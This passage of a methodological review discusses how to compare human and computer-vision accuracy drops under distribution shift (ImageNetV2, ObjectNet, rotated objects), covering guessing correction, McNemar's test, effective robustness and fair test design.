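Papers also often write "percent" when they mean percentage points. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023), which introduces another object test set, gives the original ObjectNet result as a drop of about 40–45%, but this range is in percentage points. ResNet-152's accuracy fell to 29%, a relative drop of roughly 60%.

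### Scores near the ceiling

When viewers get almost everything right on both sets, their scores may not show a real difference in difficulty. In the untimed test by Ollikka and colleagues, rotation did not appear to reduce accuracy, although it had reduced it by 9.6 points at 150 milliseconds. The rotated objects were still harder to recognise, but people could make up for this with enough time.

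Log-odds don't solve this problem, because when accuracy is near 100%, they depend on a handful of images. Human C's accuracy on objects rose from 99.1% on the original images to 99.8% on ImageNetV2. This raised the log-odds by 1.5, which is more than FixRes's fell, but only about four photographs account for the difference.

A better solution is to make the task hard enough that people make some errors, by shortening exposures or using classes that are easier to confuse. Response times can also help, since people may slow down before they start to make mistakes.

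### Correcting for guesses

A viewer who has to choose from k names and doesn't recognise the object will still be right about once in k tries. If r is the share of images the viewer recognises, the expected accuracy is

a = r + (1 − r)/k,

and solving for r gives

r = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The five vision networks in the test with unusual poses averaged 67.1% on rotated objects. Because the test offered two choices, they recognised only 34.2% after correcting for guessing. If they had scored 67.1% with 50 choices, the corrected figure would be 66.4%, and with 1,000 choices it would remain 67.1%. Guessing is therefore a serious problem only in the two-choice test.

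With two choices, the correction doubles every drop. The networks' drop rises from 32.5 points to 65, and the drop for people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds rises from 20.4 to 40.8. The drops stay in the same order, but they compare differently with those from other experiments. In the timed test with 50 names, ResNet-50 lost 27 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet, which is similar to the networks' 32.5 points before correction but much smaller than their 65 once both figures are corrected.

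The formula assumes that a viewer who fails to recognise the object picks at random. This is unlikely to hold in the test by Ollikka and colleagues, because they chose the wrong name from a network's mistakes. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on the rotated objects, which the formula converts to −8.4%, and a share of recognised images can't be negative. Corrected scores from this test are best read as rough estimates.

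*Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) discusses the same relation in reverse. An earlier experiment with visual puzzles reported the human result as β, the share of people who worked out the rule. Other researchers had converted β to an accuracy of (1 + β)/2, assuming that people who work out the rule then make no errors and the rest guess. The paper argues that this conversion overestimates people and underestimates machines.

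### Comparing answers image by image

Two viewers who label the same photographs can be compared more precisely than their accuracies suggest. If the person alone is right on b images and the model alone on c, the statistic for McNemar's test is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05.

On ImageNetV2, Human B's net lead over FixRes was about 43 images. The p-value of 0.0002 that Shankar and colleagues report implies that Human B was right on about 87 images that FixRes missed, while FixRes was right on about 43 that Human B missed.

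This test compares accuracies on only one set of images. To compare the drops, a researcher could score each image +1 if only the person is right, −1 if only the model is right and 0 otherwise, and then compare the average scores on the new and old sets. Because this method pairs the person's and the model's answers to each image, it would narrow the three-point margin for Human D and FixRes, but only slightly if their errors overlap as little as those of Human B and FixRes seem to.

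### Distance from the line

A drop in points can also mislead when the two viewers are both models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Rohan Taori and colleagues, gives an invented example. One model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images but loses 14 points instead of five. Since old and new accuracy rise together in a regular way, Taori and colleagues ask whether a model does better on the new images than its old accuracy would predict. They call this effective robustness:

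effective robustness = new accuracy − β(old accuracy).

Here β is the line that relates old to new accuracy, fitted to 78 ordinary models trained only on ImageNet's training set. The team fits it to log-odds rather than percentages. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) use a similar transformation based on the normal curve. They explain that a quantity limited to between 0 and 100% can follow a straight line only over part of its range. A line fitted on their scale accounts for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy among 219 models.

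The distances from this line are small. FixRes scores 0.95 points more on ImageNetV2 than the line predicts. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 scores 1.1 points more, so its accuracy drops by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. The largest distance among the networks more accurate than ResNet-50 is 2.1 points.

Human D's lead over FixRes on ImageNetV2 was 5.2 points, from almost the same starting accuracy. This puts the person about five points above what a strong model achieved from the same level. (The distances for models use stored labels and the human comparison uses multi-label accuracy, so the two can't simply be added.)

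A network can score far above the line and still be less accurate than an ordinary one. Networks trained on images with small changes meant to fool them scored on average 6.7 points above the line on the most difficult of several neighbouring video frames. But those based on ResNet-50 were still 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. Their accuracy on the original frames had fallen so far that the line predicted very low accuracy on the difficult ones.

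The method also works only if the models' accuracies on the two test sets fall near a line. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a new one. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital. On ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, the trend bends. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to zero, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. The trend should bend in the same way on poses selected because a particular network misclassified them.

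### What makes a comparison fair

These calculations can't correct for a test that gave people and models different tasks. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They seem to know that things fall, but their poor hand control hides this knowledge.

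Firestone wants comparisons to be "species-fair", so that success or failure doesn't depend on such limitations. He proposes three ways to do this, which are to give machines the limitations of people, give people the limitations of machines, or adapt the task to each. The timed tests use the second, since a brief flash and a mask bring human vision somewhat closer to a network's single pass. Firestone also notes that machines often have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people can answer more freely, as they did in the early human test on ObjectNet. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) repeats his warning about how researchers administer tests.

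A fair test can remove a difference or reverse it. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reexamined an experiment with small pieces of photographs. The original researchers had cropped or blurred each picture until most people could no longer name the object. At that point, human accuracy fell by 71 percentage points on average, while the accuracy of computer vision programs fell by only 14. The researchers concluded that the programs lacked something essential to human recognition. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network to find the smallest pieces it could recognise. Its confidence in the correct answer then fell by 99 points.

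The original experiment used image pieces selected to be at the limit of human ability, so people's accuracy was bound to fall steeply. Poses chosen because EfficientNet failed on them bias the comparison the other way, by exaggerating the model's fall.

Viewing time is harder to match because an ordinary network has no equivalent. Funke and colleagues suggest choosing the exposure time according to the ability under study. Brief flashes test recognition at a glance, but testing whether people can identify the object at all requires giving them as long as they need. It makes sense to report both results, since they differ so much.

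*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people and algorithms should complete the same trials, and that the human sample should be large enough and new to the task. Shankar and colleagues meet the first condition but not the second, since their five labelers were also the study's authors. The test with unusual poses, which used students, comes closer to meeting both.

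An accuracy drop is less sensitive to unfair conditions than a single score, because help that raises accuracy by the same number of points on both sets cancels out when we subtract one accuracy from the other.

### The human tests side by side

The table shows that the main experiments have little in common. Drops are in percentage points, not corrected for guessing, and a negative drop means people did better on the shifted images.

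| | Shankar and colleagues | Barbu and colleagues | Mayo and colleagues | Ollikka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | ImageNet to ObjectNet | ImageNet to ObjectNet, cropped | Upright to rotated objects |
| Participants | 5 trained authors | 7 annotators | 2,647 crowd workers | 24 students |
| Task | Pick one class | Name objects in the scene | Pick one name | Pick one name |
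| Choices | 1,000 | No list | 50 | 2 |
| Viewing time | Unlimited, median 26 seconds | Not reported | 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds | 40 or 150 milliseconds, then unlimited |
| Aids | Guide and 100 examples per class | Not reported | Names read beforehand | None |
| Answer key | Any label the experts accepted | Rule not reported | Object label in the dataset | Known 3D object |
| Human drop | −0.5 to 0.9 | Unknown, no ImageNet score | About 7 at 250 milliseconds, very little at 10 seconds | 20.4 at 40 milliseconds, 9.6 at 150, −0.9 unlimited |
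| Model drop | 5 to 8 | 40 to 45 | 5 to 27 for four models | 32.5 for five vision networks |

The seven-point drop at 250 milliseconds is in the share of images that most workers recognised, so it is only roughly comparable with the other drops. The vision-language models in the last column lost between 1.4 and 46.4 points.

Averaging the human drops or ranking the shifts by them would be a mistake. The −0.9 for rotated objects doesn't show that rotation is easier than the change to ImageNetV2, because the rotation test offered two names and the ImageNetV2 test offered 1,000. Except in the column for Barbu and colleagues, comparing people with models within a column is safer, because both saw the same images and chose from the same options.

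### Whether people have a home distribution

Each of these drops measures the effect of a shift only if the original images are in some sense more familiar to the test subject than the new ones. This is true for a network trained on ImageNet. But a person has been looking at the world since birth, and ImageNet is a tiny fraction of what that person has seen, so one could object that both sets were equally familiar to Human D. If so, a drop near zero shows only that the two sets are about equally hard for people, and is little evidence of how people cope with a real shift.

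Shankar and colleagues suspect that drawing training and test images from the same source favours models over people, who are "less focused on one specific distribution". Funke and colleagues point out that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to an experiment, so it is hard to tell whether they do well because of how their visual system works or because of how much they have seen.

Under this objection, the measured drops are still correct, but people's advantage comes from their broad experience. If so, models with equally broad training should also lose little accuracy. FixRes lost 5.9 points despite training on a billion Instagram photographs, but this doesn't clearly count against the explanation, because FixRes was then trained on ImageNet too, which gave it a home distribution.

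The wider evidence from 2020 is mixed. Among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested, the Instagram networks were mostly one to one and a half points above the line on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images was slightly below it. Training on fewer classes, or on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, lowered accuracy but left models on the same line. Evidently, adding more images of the same kind doesn't raise models above the line, though adding more varied images sometimes does. Taori and colleagues concluded that even 1,000 times as much data was far from closing the gap.

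Later results fit the objection better. In the timed test, the broadly trained CLIP model, which had no extra training on ImageNet photographs, lost about five points between ImageNet and ObjectNet, while ResNet-50 lost 27. ViT-3B, a large network from 2022, probably lost less than three points on ImageNetV2. Broad training may therefore explain a good part of the difference between people and the networks of 2020.

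These figures don't measure how much accuracy the strongest models of 2026 lose, and those models' reported scores alone would not be enough to compare them with people. Developers usually report top-1 accuracy against the stored labels, on all 10,000 images of ImageNetV2 and on the 113 ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet. None of the human tests in the table used either format. A fair update would test current models on exactly the images that people saw and score them with the same answer keys.

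The objection applies less to two of the human results. The labelers probably knew few of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds before they started, and they learned much of what they knew from ImageNet's own photographs. They therefore had something like a home distribution for dogs, but they were about as accurate on the new dog images as on the original ones. With so few dog images, the margin of error is around ten points, so this is only weak evidence.

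Unusual poses are stronger evidence because people have seen far more upright chairs than upside-down ones, so rotated objects are less familiar to them. Their errors when images are flashed briefly show that the change affects them. ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd places, lies somewhere in between. Borji thought that it pushes the limits of recognition in people as well as machines. The objection is therefore most convincing for ImageNetV2, where the shift is so slight that people may not experience it as a shift.
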